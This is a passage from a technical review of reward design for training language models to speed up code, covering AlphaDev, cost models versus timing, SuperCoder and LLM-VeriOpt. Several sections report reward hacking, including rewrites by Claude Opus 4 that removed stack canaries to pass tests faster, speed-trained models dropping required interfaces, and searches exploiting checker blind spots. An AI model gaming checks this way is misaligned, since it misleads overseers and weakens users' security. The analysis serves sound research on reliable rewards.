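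Their search, which uses knowledge about sorting to discard unpromising programs, also shows that reinforcement learning was not necessary. It found a three-item program in 97 milliseconds and a five-item one in 11 minutes on an ordinary computer, while AlphaDev took 6 minutes and about 17 hours on specialized hardware. When Mankowitz and colleagues gave a STOKE-like random search a nearly optimal program to start from, it found programs of the same length as AlphaDev's for three, four and five items. AlphaDev was better at finding programs from scratch and fast programs with branches.

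### Program length and running time

Counting instructions is reliable and takes little compute, but it helps only if shorter programs are faster. Mankowitz and colleagues checked this on correct sorting programs of various lengths from the random search. The table gives the correlation between length and running time, where 1 means time rises steadily with length, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means longer programs tend to be faster.

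| Items | Fixed length, no branches | Variable length, with branches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (or up to 3) | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 4 (or up to 4) | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| 5 (or up to 5) | 0.98 | −0.68 |

A longer program with branches can contain separate code for each list length and execute only a small part of it on any one list. In the variable five-item case, a reward for short programs would tend to favor slow ones. Length was also a poor guide to speed in a programming-contest task, where AlphaDev's solution was faster than the human one but had 29 instructions instead of 13. AlphaDev's solution replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

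Even in code without branches, length predicts speed less reliably than these correlations suggest. An engineer who reviewed AlphaDev's sorting code cautioned that removing an instruction does not always make code faster, because processors run several instructions at once. The instruction that AlphaDev's sort3 omits copies one register to another. Modern processors usually handle such copies by relabeling registers, without using an arithmetic unit, but the instruction still has to be decoded and takes up space in the instruction cache.

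Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of the shortest programs they found for sorting three items. All had the same number of instructions, but the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9. On the same test, AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds, ranking 1,494th among all the programs tested, and an ordinary C++ version took 6.6. A correlation of 1.00 is inconsistent with such a wide spread, so the programs in the supplement's sample were probably much more alike.

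Neri also wrote a plain C++ version of the usual three-step network. It compiled to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast, depending on the compiler and processor. In Ullrich and Hack's separate test of three-item lists, AlphaDev's version was slightly faster than Neri's best. One extra copy instruction evidently doesn't determine which program is faster.

AlphaDev's shortest program for sorting five items had 42 instructions, but the team used one with 43 in the library code because it led to more efficient C++.

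### The baselines behind 70% and 1.7%

Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for lists of five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. Both figures compare the new code with libc++'s previous code. This table shows the change in running time for some of the processors and number types they tested:

| Items | Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | ARMv8, 32-bit integers | AMD Zen 2, 32-bit integers | Intel Skylake, floating-point |
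|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55% | −51% | −60% | −61% |
| 4 | −64% | −58% | −70% | −69% |
| 5 | −71% | −61% | −70% | −71% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | not significant | +1.2% |

A 71% reduction in running time makes a five-item sort 3.4 times as fast. The 1.7% gain for long lists matches the result for one of nine combinations of processor and number type. The other eight range from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, and the average gain is about 1%. These figures imply that the old short routines took up only about 3% of the time for a long sort on the ARM processor.

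The old short routines used `if` statements, as the code in *Reapply "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"* (Klauser, 2024) shows. A processor predicts which way each branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often on random data. AlphaDev's versions avoid this delay by using conditional moves instead of branches.

For four items, AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the standard network, and the code that went into libc++ is five ordinary compare-and-swap steps. That code still took 58% to 70% less time than the old code on 32-bit integers. So nearly all of the headline gain on short lists comes from removing branches, and very little from the instruction AlphaDev saved. Mankowitz and colleagues mention both causes but do not measure them separately.

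AlphaDev's gain is much smaller against a stronger baseline. The human-written variable-length sorts already used branchless networks once they had determined the list's length. AlphaDev's versions took 3.9%, 5.3% and 5.8% less time than these for lists of up to three, four and five items. Its four-item version sorts three items first and then inserts the fourth if there is one. libc++'s old four-item routine also sorted three items and then inserted the fourth, using branches, though Mankowitz and colleagues call AlphaDev's approach completely different from the human benchmark.

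Branchless short sorts also predated AlphaDev. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) used them for the shortest pieces in quicksort, which repeatedly splits a list into smaller and larger values. Judging by the number of comparisons and swaps, the programs should have had no real advantage, but they were significantly faster because processors could run the instructions in parallel and avoid branches.

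The patch that brought branchless sorts to libc++, D118029, is AlphaDev's own contribution. *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022) is by Marco Gelmi, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper. LLVM accepted the patch in April 2022, 14 months before the paper was published, and it is sometimes mistaken for earlier work by others. The patch shows that libc++ lacked branchless versions of these routines, but not that nobody had written any.

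For comparison, *Modify std::sort*, a patch proposed in March 2022 by the developer nilayvaish, changed how libc++ splits a list of numbers. It reported up to 50% better performance from avoiding branches in that step. In 2024, Klauser simplified libc++'s sorting code, including AlphaDev's routines, but kept the shortened step from sort3. Developers first withdrew the change because it appeared to slow down sorting of short lists, then restored it because it also sped up sorting of longer ones.

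### Tests inside complete sorting programs

Tunney tested C versions of AlphaDev's routines inside a quicksort on an Intel processor. Her program sorted 255 megabytes of integers per second with them, and 275 when it instead sorted all short pieces with insertion sort, a very simple method that builds up a sorted list one item at a time. One program on one computer is weak evidence about libc++, but it shows that a faster short routine can fail to speed up a complete sort. A library that sorts with vector instructions, also from Google, reached 1,155 megabytes per second on the same computer.

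Ullrich and Hack put the three-item programs into quicksort and merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. These are total times in milliseconds:

| Three-item routine | Quicksort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest from Ullrich and Hack's search | 759 | 1,223 |
| Neri's best | 776 | 1,220 |
| AlphaDev's | 787 | 1,297 |
| C++ standard library sort | 810 | 1,359 |

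AlphaDev's routine reduced the time by 3% to 5% compared with calling the standard library, and other short routines did slightly better. The instruction counts show that Neri's entry in both columns is the 15-instruction program, which puts negative numbers after positive ones. Unless Ullrich and Hack corrected it or used only nonnegative numbers, the fastest merge sort in their comparison gave wrong results.

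Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) report larger gains in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*. With AlphaDev's routines for six, seven and eight items, merge sort ran at least 1.5 times as fast on random lists and about twice as fast on sorted ones. Quicksort gained at most 25% on random lists, and most versions gained almost nothing. However, the baseline programs split lists down to single items, which practical libraries avoid because it is slow. Aly and colleagues did not test any other routine for short pieces, such as insertion sort or a standard network, so the gains may come from stopping the splitting early rather than from AlphaDev's routines in particular.

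Aly and colleagues report that a merge sort with AlphaDev routines only for six, seven and eight items was nearly twice as fast on a list of 10,000 items. If the program followed the published pseudocode, those routines cannot explain the speedup, because it would never have used them. Repeatedly halving 10,000 items gives pieces of 9 or 10 items and then pieces of 4 or 5.

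## Predicted latency and measured runtime as objectives

AlphaDev scored some programs by their length and others by their measured running time. Anyone who designs a speed reward faces a similar choice between predicting a program's speed and measuring it. A cost model gives the same prediction for a program every time, but that prediction can be consistently wrong. A measurement captures what happens on the machine, including delays the program didn't cause. An optimizer can earn an undeserved reward from either kind of error.

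### From instruction counts to learned predictors

The simplest way to estimate a program's runtime is to count its instructions. A slightly better way is to add up their latencies, as STOKE and GreenThumb do. This accounts for division being slower than addition, but it ignores how processors overlap instructions that don't depend on each other.

Suppose a program adds eight unsigned integers, each addition takes one cycle, and the processor can do four additions at once. Here are two ways to write it:

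```
one by one:  ((((((a + b) + c) + d) + e) + f) + g) + h
in pairs:    ((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))
```

Both versions have seven additions, so both have a summed latency of 7. The first takes seven cycles because each addition needs the previous result. The second takes three, with four additions in the first cycle, two in the second and one in the third. A search that minimizes summed latency would score the two versions equally.

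The second version isn't always faster. If a loop adds up a new group of eight numbers on each pass, the processor can start on one group before it has finished the previous one. Its speed then depends on how fast it can read the numbers from memory. At two reads per cycle, both versions take about four cycles per group. Because the faster choice depends on the surrounding code, a model given only the seven additions can't reliably predict it.

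Pipeline simulators track which instructions can overlap. For example, llvm-mca simulates a sequence running repeatedly, using LLVM's processor descriptions. It works on machine code, so Liao and colleagues had to compile their LLVM IR rules before checking them with it. It also leaves out delays in the processor's front end, which fetches and decodes instructions. Abel and Reineke (2021) present *uiCA*, a more detailed simulator for Intel Core processors released between 2011 and 2021. Intel had not documented many of the necessary details, so Abel and Reineke worked them out by timing small test programs.

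A learned predictor relies on timing data instead of a description of the processor. In *Ithemal*, Mendis, Renda and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict how many cycles a sequence of instructions takes. For one Intel processor, they collected about 1.4 million distinct code fragments, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. Supporting another processor requires new measurements but no new description. The network processed about 40 times as many instructions per second as timing the code did.

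Two of their examples show how hand-written models go wrong. Intel processors have a shortcut for setting a register to zero, so 100 repetitions of one such instruction took 32 cycles. llvm-mca predicted 100 because it did not model the shortcut. For a shift followed by a copy of the result, llvm-mca predicted 50 cycles instead of the true 83 because it used Intel's documented speed for the shift, which assumes that no instruction has to wait for another. Ithemal predicted 35 cycles for the first example and 83 for the second.

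### Accuracy on measured basic blocks

Researchers usually test these models on basic blocks, which are stretches of code without jumps, except possibly at the end. BHive is a collection of more than 300,000 such blocks from real programs, with the average number of cycles each takes when it runs repeatedly. On BHive's original measurements for Intel's Skylake processor, llvm-mca had an average error of 28% and Ithemal 9.5%. To put these figures in context, Abel and Reineke tried a formula that ignores what the instructions do and whether they depend on each other:

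> cycles = the largest of (instructions ÷ 4), (memory reads ÷ 2) and (memory writes)

Its average error was 17%, well below llvm-mca's.

Some of the apparent error came from BHive. Almost 20,000 of its recorded times were shorter than the processor can achieve. BHive also repeats a block by copying it many times in a row, whereas several of the models assume a loop. The difference can be large because the processor decodes a loop once and reuses the result. One short sequence took 3.44 cycles per repetition as copied code and one cycle in a loop, even though the loop had an extra instruction.

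Abel and Reineke removed unsuitable blocks, timed the rest more carefully and added loop versions. The table shows their results for Skylake, except for the last column, which is an estimate based on the rank correlations they report.

| Model | Average error, copied code | Average error, loops | Pairs of loops ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 17.3% | 10.0% | 10% |
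| llvm-mca | 15.6% | 12.0% | 10% |
| IACA 3.0, Intel's own tool | 13.5% | 14.3% | 9% |
| Ithemal | 8.3% | 13.7% | 12% |
| uiCA | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Ithemal did worse on loops, probably because its training measurements came from copied code. Abel and Reineke expect that retraining would help.

An optimizer only has to pick the faster candidate, so a model's ranking of candidates matters more than its prediction error. But the pairs in the last column are mostly unrelated blocks, whose running times can be far apart. Two candidates for the same reference program are often much closer, so most of these models would probably misrank them more often than they misrank the pairs in the table.

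### What static models miss and how a search exploits it

uiCA's accuracy holds only under conditions that Abel and Reineke list. Every memory access finds its data in the fastest cache, the processor predicts every branch correctly, and no instruction's speed depends on its inputs. They removed blocks that break these conditions, including all those with divisions or square roots. Real programs often break them. A candidate that replaces a calculation with a large table may look fast to the model but keep waiting for main memory. The surrounding code matters too, and *CesASMe and Staticdeps* (2024) notes that even measuring a block outside its program does not always give the right figure.

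A model of basic blocks also doesn't account for how often each block runs. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of adding the numbers from 1 to n. A loop uses one addition per pass, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs an addition, a multiplication and a division by two. A model that compares one pass of the loop with the formula will rate the loop as faster, even though the loop makes a million passes when n = 1,000,000.

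Even random prediction errors inflate the reported improvement when an optimizer keeps the candidate with the lowest predicted latency. Suppose 1,000 candidates all take 100 cycles, and the model's predictions are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest prediction will be about 68 on average, so the optimizer will report a 32% reduction in latency even though every candidate takes 100 cycles.

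Systematic errors are worse because a search can exploit them repeatedly. OSACA, another static analyzer, ignores instructions it doesn't support, so they add nothing to its prediction. A search that minimizes that prediction would favor candidates full of unsupported instructions. With llvm-mca, a search could similarly choose instructions that are slow to decode.

One of Abel and Reineke's conditions is that the code comes from a compiler or a "reasonably competent, non-adversarial programmer". A search under a speed reward is neither, and it may also produce code unlike any the model has been tested on. *AnICA* (2022), which looks for disagreements between such models, uses 2,940 instruction forms, 68% of which never occur in BHive. A low average error on BHive is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the strange code a superoptimizer might produce.

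### Timing the same program twice

Measuring runtime avoids these modeling errors but adds noise. Shypula and colleagues measured that noise by timing 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a benchmarking tool. Every pair should have shown a speedup of 1, but the average was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91.

Averaging runtime ratios helps explain why identical programs seem to get faster. If a disturbance doubles the runtime of one program in a pair, the ratio is 2 or 0.5, depending on which program it hits, and the average of those two is 1.25. Keeping the best of several attempts makes the problem worse. If an optimizer submits eight unchanged copies and the timings are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one lands in the top 5% of measured speedups.

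Shypula and colleagues therefore switched to gem5, which simulates a processor and its caches running a program on a given input. The same program always gets the same time, unless the simulation hits their two-minute limit. They used gem5 to label PIE, more than 77,000 pairs of C++ programs, each with a slower and a faster version by the same programmer. After training on PIE and on synthetic examples, GPT-3.5 produced programs that were 6.86 times as fast as the originals on average, taking the fastest program that passed all the tests from eight attempts. The average for individual human programmers was 3.66 times.

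gem5 solves the problem of noise, but a simulated processor may still differ from a real one. PIE used a single simulated Skylake configuration, and a model trained on its scores could learn tricks that work only there. The appeal of repeatable scores has lasted, however, and *ECO* (2025) still used gem5 to evaluate its optimized programs.

### Chambon and colleagues' tests and timing service

Chambon and colleagues trained language models on measured running time instead. The tests that came with their programming problems took 0.088 seconds on average, which was too short for this because a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could hide a real difference.

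The team therefore built two new sets of tests. The correctness tests check whether a solution is right, while the optimization tests use large inputs to separate fast solutions from slow ones. In a sample of 257 problems, 8.27% of known wrong solutions passed the original tests, and the new correctness tests reduced this to 2.11%. Some of these tests rejected solutions recorded as correct, either because the solutions had hidden bugs or because the tests were invalid. The team removed tests that too many of these solutions failed, then kept the 1,302 problems on which human solutions differed enough in speed.

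Solutions were first timed on the training machines, where the rank of unchanged code varied between reruns. The gap between its best and worst ranks over many reruns averaged 41.2 percentage points across 23 problems. The standard deviation was about 11 points, still enough to move code in or out of the fastest 30%. The local times could also reverse a comparison between models. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, the smaller model trained only for correctness appeared to beat the one trained for speed.

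The team moved the timing to a separate service that gives each run its own processor cores and a fixed amount of memory. In repeated runs there, the standard deviation of a solution's rank fell to about 2 points. The service's speed still drifted over the months, so old timings of human solutions were no longer comparable with new ones. The team corrected them with a formula fitted to fresh runs:

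> corrected time = 0.63 × stored time + 0.053 seconds

This raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh results from 0.54 to 0.96.

When the service fails to return a result, the system runs the solution locally. If the solution succeeds on an optimization test, the system ignores the local time and records a timeout of 10 seconds. Without this rule, a solution that used so much memory that the service failed could earn a better score from the faster local timer. On correctness tests, the system uses the local verdict but not the local time, so it doesn't mark a correct solution wrong because the service failed.

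### Which speed rewards worked

The team compared several ways of turning these times into a reward. The simplest gave correct solutions a higher reward for a shorter average running time. Another gave correct solutions a reward between 0 and 1 based on their rank among human solutions, and gave wrong ones −1. The most successful gave a positive reward only to correct solutions that ranked in the fastest 30%, and −1 to all others, including correct but slower ones.

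The table shows how often the smallest model, with seven billion parameters, met three standards on the 302 test problems.

| Reward during training | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness only, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Shorter average time, if correct | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
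| Better rank, if correct | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Correct and in the fastest 30%, or nothing | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Correctness and speed scores added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chambon and colleagues write that the simple time reward reduced correctness by 2–4%. The fairer comparison is with the model trained for correctness on the same new tests, and the table shows a loss of about 8% relative to that model.

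The last two rows show results without a correctness gate. When the team added the two scores, fast but wrong code could still earn part of the reward, and correctness fell by 11 percentage points. When the reward counted only speed, the model stopped producing any correct solutions.

The all-or-nothing reward worked best even though it ignores most of the information in the timings. Chambon and colleagues think this is because a finely graded reward passes timing noise on to the model, while a threshold filters out much of it. Ranking also makes problems comparable, because one second may be fast for one problem and slow for another.

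The gains carried over to two models with 32 billion parameters. Compared with training for correctness on the same new tests, the share of solutions that were correct and in the faster half rose from 28.7% to 39.6% for one model and from 35.6% to 50.4% for the other. On the same comparison, the first model's correctness fell from 60.0% to 55.7%. Chambon and colleagues describe correctness as preserved, but for that model this holds only against training on the original tests. A reward that still gave some credit to slower correct solutions kept its correctness at 59.6%, with 36.3% in the faster half.

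On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems, the second model's typical correct solution was faster in 83% of comparisons with the version trained only for correctness, excluding ties. But the second model solved fewer problems (53.9% versus 56.4%), and most of the drop was on hard ones.

The second model mostly learned fairly mundane optimizations. Another language model compared the speed-trained model's best solutions with those of the correctness-only version and classified 174 pairs. The speed-trained model won through faster input and output in 47% of the pairs, through small savings such as stopping a loop early in 34%, and through a method that scales better to large inputs in 13%.

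The speed-trained models also tended to drop class wrappers and other structure that some benchmarks need to call a solution. Programs without this structure still passed the training tests, so removing it saved time without lowering the reward. Chambon and colleagues suggest adding constraints that preserve a program's interface.

### Searching with a model and accepting on measurement

Cost models suit short, branch-free code whose data is already in registers or the fastest cache. Runtime differences in such code may be only a few cycles, which are hard to measure, and a search may have to compare millions of candidates. LLM-VeriOpt, which trains a language model to speed up code, also scores speed by estimated latency. Simple cost models can fail on code with branches. For example, program length failed as a measure of speed for AlphaDev's variable-length sorts.

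Measuring runtime suits whole programs and changes to the algorithm or memory use, where the gains can be large compared with the noise. It needs realistic inputs, an isolated machine and enough repetitions. A simulator such as gem5 is a compromise for programs too complex for a static model, when repeatable scores matter more than an exact match to one machine.

Many optimizers need both predicted latency and measured runtime, because the most accurate methods are too slow to guide a large search. For example, uiCA takes about a tenth of a second per block. At its peak, STOKE considered more than 50,000 proposals a second, and uiCA would need almost an hour and a half to score that many. To keep its search fast, STOKE uses summed instruction latencies and times only the most promising candidates at the end.

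Filtering candidates by predicted latency before timing them resembles testing programs before trying to prove them correct. The filter is less reliable, though, because a cost model can discard the fastest program, while a valid test never rejects a correct one. The optimizer therefore has to keep every candidate whose predicted latency exceeds the lowest by no more than the model's error could explain. A narrower margin leaves fewer programs to time but makes it more likely that the fastest one has been discarded.

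The final measurement is also biased, because the fastest of many noisy timings is probably partly luck. Timing the winner again, alternating with the reference program, gives a fairer estimate. Timing an unchanged copy of the reference as if it were a candidate also helps. If the copy appears to be 1.12 times as fast, as in the PIE experiment, a candidate with a measured speedup of 1.1 may be no faster than the reference.

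## SuperCoder and LLM-VeriOpt, language models trained to speed up code

SuperCoder and LLM-VeriOpt rewrite existing code, whereas the models that Chambon and colleagues trained write solutions to programming problems from scratch. Each rewrite can therefore be checked against the original program. To earn a reward, SuperCoder's assembly code has to pass tests, while LLM-VeriOpt's LLVM IR has to pass Alive2, the solver-based checker for LLVM. Either model could return the original program unchanged, which is always correct but never faster, and the two rewards treat such copies very differently.

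### SuperCoder's reward for measured speedup

In *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to speed up the assembly code that GCC produces at `-O3`, its highest standard optimization level. They used 8,072 C programs from programming contests and held out 200 for evaluation. The programs average 22 lines of C and 130 lines of assembly, and many contain loops. The model is given the C source and GCC's assembly but not the tests.

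Many of the contest programs are incorrect, so the team ran each program to get the expected outputs. A candidate passes if it produces the same outputs as the original program on the tests, even if the original is wrong.

The team compared two rewards. The first has the same form as the one in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* but uses measured running times: a candidate earns its speedup over GCC's code if every test passes, and 0 otherwise. The second gives partial credit:

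> reward = −1 if the candidate does not compile
>
> reward = share of tests passed, if it compiles but fails any test
>
> reward = 1 + α × speedup, if it passes every test

| Training | Passed every test | Average speedup over GCC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 1.10 |
| Partial credit | 94.5% | 1.38 |
| Speed only, if every test passes | 96.0% | 1.47 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the simpler reward trains the model better, because the untrained model already passed often enough that correctness was not the bottleneck. The evidence for this is weak. In the revised version of the paper, *SuperCoder* (2025), the simpler reward gives 95.0% correctness and a speedup of 1.46 ± 0.12 (95% confidence interval), a range that includes 1.38.

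The two rewards also create almost the same incentives. Suppose a rewrite would be twice as fast as GCC's code if it is correct, and would fail one of nine tests if it isn't. Under the simpler reward, the rewrite has a higher expected reward than a copy of GCC's code if its chance of being correct is above 50%. With partial credit and α = 5, one of the values the team tried, the threshold is 51%.

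Much of the gain from training was in reliability. When the team kept the fastest correct result from eight attempts at each program, the untrained model's speedup was close to what the trained model achieved in one attempt. With eight attempts, the trained model achieved a speedup of 1.93×.

These averages count a candidate that fails or runs slower than GCC's code as a speedup of 1, because a user could keep GCC's version. This floor turns timing noise into apparent gains. If an unchanged copy is equally likely to measure 10% faster or 10% slower, it scores 1.05 on average. But noise of that size can't explain the main result, because at least three quarters of the trained model's rewrites were at least 1.21 times as fast as GCC's code.

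Some of the potential gains come from changes that GCC wasn't free to make. In one example, language models replaced a loop that counts the 1 bits in a number with `popcnt`, a single instruction that does the same job. By default, GCC produces code for every 64-bit x86 processor, and the oldest ones lack `popcnt`, so GCC can use it only if the user sets an option. The faster program would crash on one of those old processors, and tests on a newer machine can't detect this. Wei and colleagues do warn that speedups may not carry over to other machines.

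### What nine tests miss

Each program has about nine tests. If a wrong candidate fails on 5% of inputs, nine random tests will all miss the error 63% of the time. Wei and colleagues defend their tests by pointing out that they run 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches in the evaluation programs. But a test can run a line without using a value that exposes an error there. This code adds up an array of 32-bit integers:

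```c
long long total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += a[i];
```

One short array is enough to run every line of the code. A candidate that keeps the total in 32 bits instead of 64 can add twice as many numbers with each vector instruction, but it gives the right answer only until the total exceeds about 2.1 billion.

The training setup reduces the risk of stored answers. The model never sees the tests, and training went through the programs only once, so it had little chance to learn any particular program's expected outputs. A shortcut that works on many programs is more likely to persist, because each program that passes with it makes the model more likely to use it again.

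Removing stack canaries is a shortcut of this kind. A stack canary is a secret number that a function places in memory when it starts and checks before it returns. If an input overruns a buffer, it usually overwrites the canary too, and the program stops before an attacker can exploit the damage. Normal test inputs never trigger the check, so removing it saves time without failing any test. Wei and colleagues examined rewrites by Claude Opus 4 that had passed every test and found that roughly a quarter removed canaries. Another rewrite in the paper replaces a version of `printf` that has extra safety checks with the plain one. Claude Opus 4 had not been trained with SuperCoder's reward, but that reward would favor the same edits.

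A proof of refinement would not protect the canary either, because the canary matters only after a buffer overflow, which is undefined behavior in C. The correctness gate has to check for such protections separately.

Wei and colleagues relied on tests because existing equivalence checkers for assembly could not handle the loops and branches in these programs.

### How LLM-VeriOpt works up to a speed reward

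LLVM IR has a stronger checker, Alive2. In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to do the work of InstCombine, LLVM's main peephole pass. The model rewrites one function at a time. The training set pairs 34,190 unoptimized functions from the LLVM and GCC test suites with InstCombine's rewrites. They kept only functions for which Alive2 could prove the rewrite correct.

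Training the small model directly with Alive2 in the reward often failed, because so few of its rewrites passed that it had little success to learn from. The team therefore trained four models in turn:

1. Model Zero came from reinforcement learning on the base model. Only 50.1% of its outputs passed Alive2, but its failures, together with Alive2's error messages, became training data.
2. The Warm-up Model learned by imitation from two kinds of example. Some showed InstCombine's rewrite straight away, and others showed a failed rewrite, Alive2's message and then the corrected version.
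3. Model-Correctness came from further reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct rewrites and for predicting Alive2's verdicts.
4. Model-Latency came from a last round of reinforcement learning, with a reward for speed. It no longer writes out error messages.

In the third stage, the reward for the model's final answer is

> reward = format × (1 + verified × (1 + match)) + similarity

Format is 1 if the answer has the required layout, verified is 1 if it passes Alive2, and match is 1 if it is identical to InstCombine's version. Each is otherwise 0. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much text the answer shares with InstCombine's version. A wrong program in the right format scores less than 2, however similar it looks, while any verified program scores at least 2. An unchanged copy of the input is verified, so it scores between 2 and 3, and an answer identical to InstCombine's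 version scores 4.

Copying is therefore the safer choice until the model is fairly good. Suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.6 and gets a reward of 2.6, while a failed attempt at InstCombine's version has a similarity of 0.9 and gets 1.9. Attempting InstCombine's version then has a higher expected reward than copying only if the model succeeds more than a third of the time.

The model also earns a reward for diagnosing its first draft. The reward is 1 if the model labels the draft correct and Alive2 verifies it. If the model predicts an error and Alive2 finds one, the reward is between 0.5 and 1, depending on how closely the model's explanation matches Alive2's message. The model could therefore earn the full reward by making a mistake it can describe perfectly and then correcting it, but Fang and colleagues found that Alive2's messages were hard enough to reproduce that the model learned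 to write correct drafts instead.

The last stage compares the candidate with the unoptimized function. If u is the estimated speedup, the reward is

> reward = 0 if Alive2 does not verify the candidate, or if u ≤ 1
>
> reward = (the smaller of 1 and (u − 1) ÷ (U − 1))^γ otherwise

The threshold U is set to the speedup that InstCombine exceeds on a fifth of the training functions, and γ is a number above 1. If U is 3 and γ is 2, a verified candidate that is twice as fast gets a reward of (1 ÷ 2)² = 0.25, one that is 1.2 times as fast gets 0.01, and one that is at least three times as fast gets 1. The exponent encourages ambitious rewrites, since in this example a 30% chance of tripling the speed has a higher expected reward than doubling it for certain.

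The limit of 1 also caps the reward for a wrong program that the checker accepts. SuperCoder's reward has no upper limit, so a wrong program that passes the tests and runs 100 times as fast gets a reward of 100, far more than most correct improvements. If Alive2 mistakenly accepted such a program in LLM-VeriOpt, its reward would be no higher than that of a good correct rewrite.

### From copies to verified rewrites

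Fang and colleagues tested the models on 4,386 other functions, all of which InstCombine would change, so a copy was never the best answer.

| Result | Base model | Model-Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, but a copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Verified and changed | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Incorrect | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Alive2 could not decide | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Excluding copies, Alive2 verified 38% of the base model's outputs and 90% of Model-Latency's. With copies included, the rates were 73.2% and 89.9%, which makes the improvement look smaller. Model Zero had a lower verification rate than the base model but produced faster code because it attempted to optimize. By the team's estimates, the base model sped up only 53 functions and slowed down 40.

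The speed reward did not reduce correctness. Alive2 had verified 89.5% of Model-Correctness's outputs before the last stage.

Some of Model-Latency's rewrites are cautious. For example, InstCombine reduces one function that always returns −159 to that constant, but the model left seven arithmetic instructions in place. Fang and colleagues suspect that training discouraged the model from doing arithmetic itself, which language models do badly. A wrong constant gets no reward, so a strict correctness check can make a model avoid the steps it tends to get wrong.

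### What the estimated speedup measures

Model-Latency's code is an estimated 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 for InstCombine (both geometric means). When Alive2 rejects a rewrite or gives an inconclusive result, the system keeps the original function, which counts as a speedup of 1. On the verified functions alone, the average works out to about 2.5. Keeping the original functions could therefore account for the whole gap with InstCombine, although the functions without a verified rewrite may have been harder to improve.

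Model-Latency's version was faster than InstCombine's on 20.1% of functions and slower on 22.6%. Choosing the better version of each function gave code 17% faster than InstCombine's alone.

These figures are sums of LLVM's latency estimates for individual instructions on a 64-bit ARM processor, not measured running times. The sums don't account for how often each instruction runs, so the reward is the same whether a calculation is inside or outside a loop. Fang and colleagues consider the estimate adequate for peephole optimization but say it would fail for larger changes such as loop unrolling.

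Unoptimized code is also a weak baseline, because it repeatedly writes variables to memory and reads them back. In one function where the model did better, InstCombine's version still stores two zeros and reads them back, while the model's version returns 0. LLVM normally leaves that cleanup to other passes, which run in ordinary optimized builds. Beating InstCombine on a fifth of functions is therefore weak evidence that the model can improve on LLVM as a whole. SuperCoder's 1.47 is a smaller number, but it comes from timing code that GCC had already fully optimized.

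Like the training set, the test set excludes functions for which Alive2 could not prove InstCombine's own rewrite correct, and its functions are short enough to fit in 2,048 tokens. Both limits make the functions easier for Alive2 to check, which partly explains why it left only 1.5% of cases undecided.

Fang and colleagues also found a couple of test cases in which Alive2 gave the wrong verdict, probably because it checks only a limited number of loop iterations. They say such errors were rare because InstCombine does not restructure loops and the reward gave the model no incentive to do so. The errors might become more common if the reward measured the time spent in loops, because a candidate that handled the first few iterations correctly and skipped the rest could pass Alive2 and earn a high reward.

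### Other places to put the check

Researchers can also leave Alive2 out of training and use it only to check the finished model's output. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) does this for lazification, which delays calculating a function's argument until the function needs it. The program can often skip the calculation if, for example, a function uses its second argument only when the first is negative, but the extra bookkeeping slows the program down if the function always uses the argument.

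The model learned by imitating Wyvern, a tool that applies lazification using hand-written rules. When a rewrite failed to compile or to pass Alive2, the model received the error message and tried again. This happened with 19 test programs, 17 of which had only syntax errors, and the model fixed all of them in two to nine rounds.

The accepted code was safe, but programs took 97% longer to run on average than with Wyvern, and only 9.8% ran faster. The model usually lazified fewer functions than Wyvern, and never more. A model that changed nothing would also have passed every equivalence check.

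The training data is a likelier cause of the model's caution than verification, the cause Singh and colleagues favor. Wyvern had left nearly three quarters of the functions in that data unchanged. The model received no feedback from Alive2 during training, and only 19 programs needed correction afterward. It is unclear how much of each rewrite the proofs covered, because lazification changes both a function and the code that calls it, while Alive2 compares one function at a time.

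The T-LLM compiler, from August 2026, uses a weaker check that combines a language model judge with CBMC, a solver-based tool that checks C programs up to a set number of loop iterations. Ye and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for the combination. If this means that about a third of wrong programs pass, the check would be dangerous in a training reward. At that rate, under SuperCoder's formula, a wrong program more than three times as fast as the reference would earn more on average than an unchanged copy. A model could raise its reward further by learning which mistakes the judge tends to miss.

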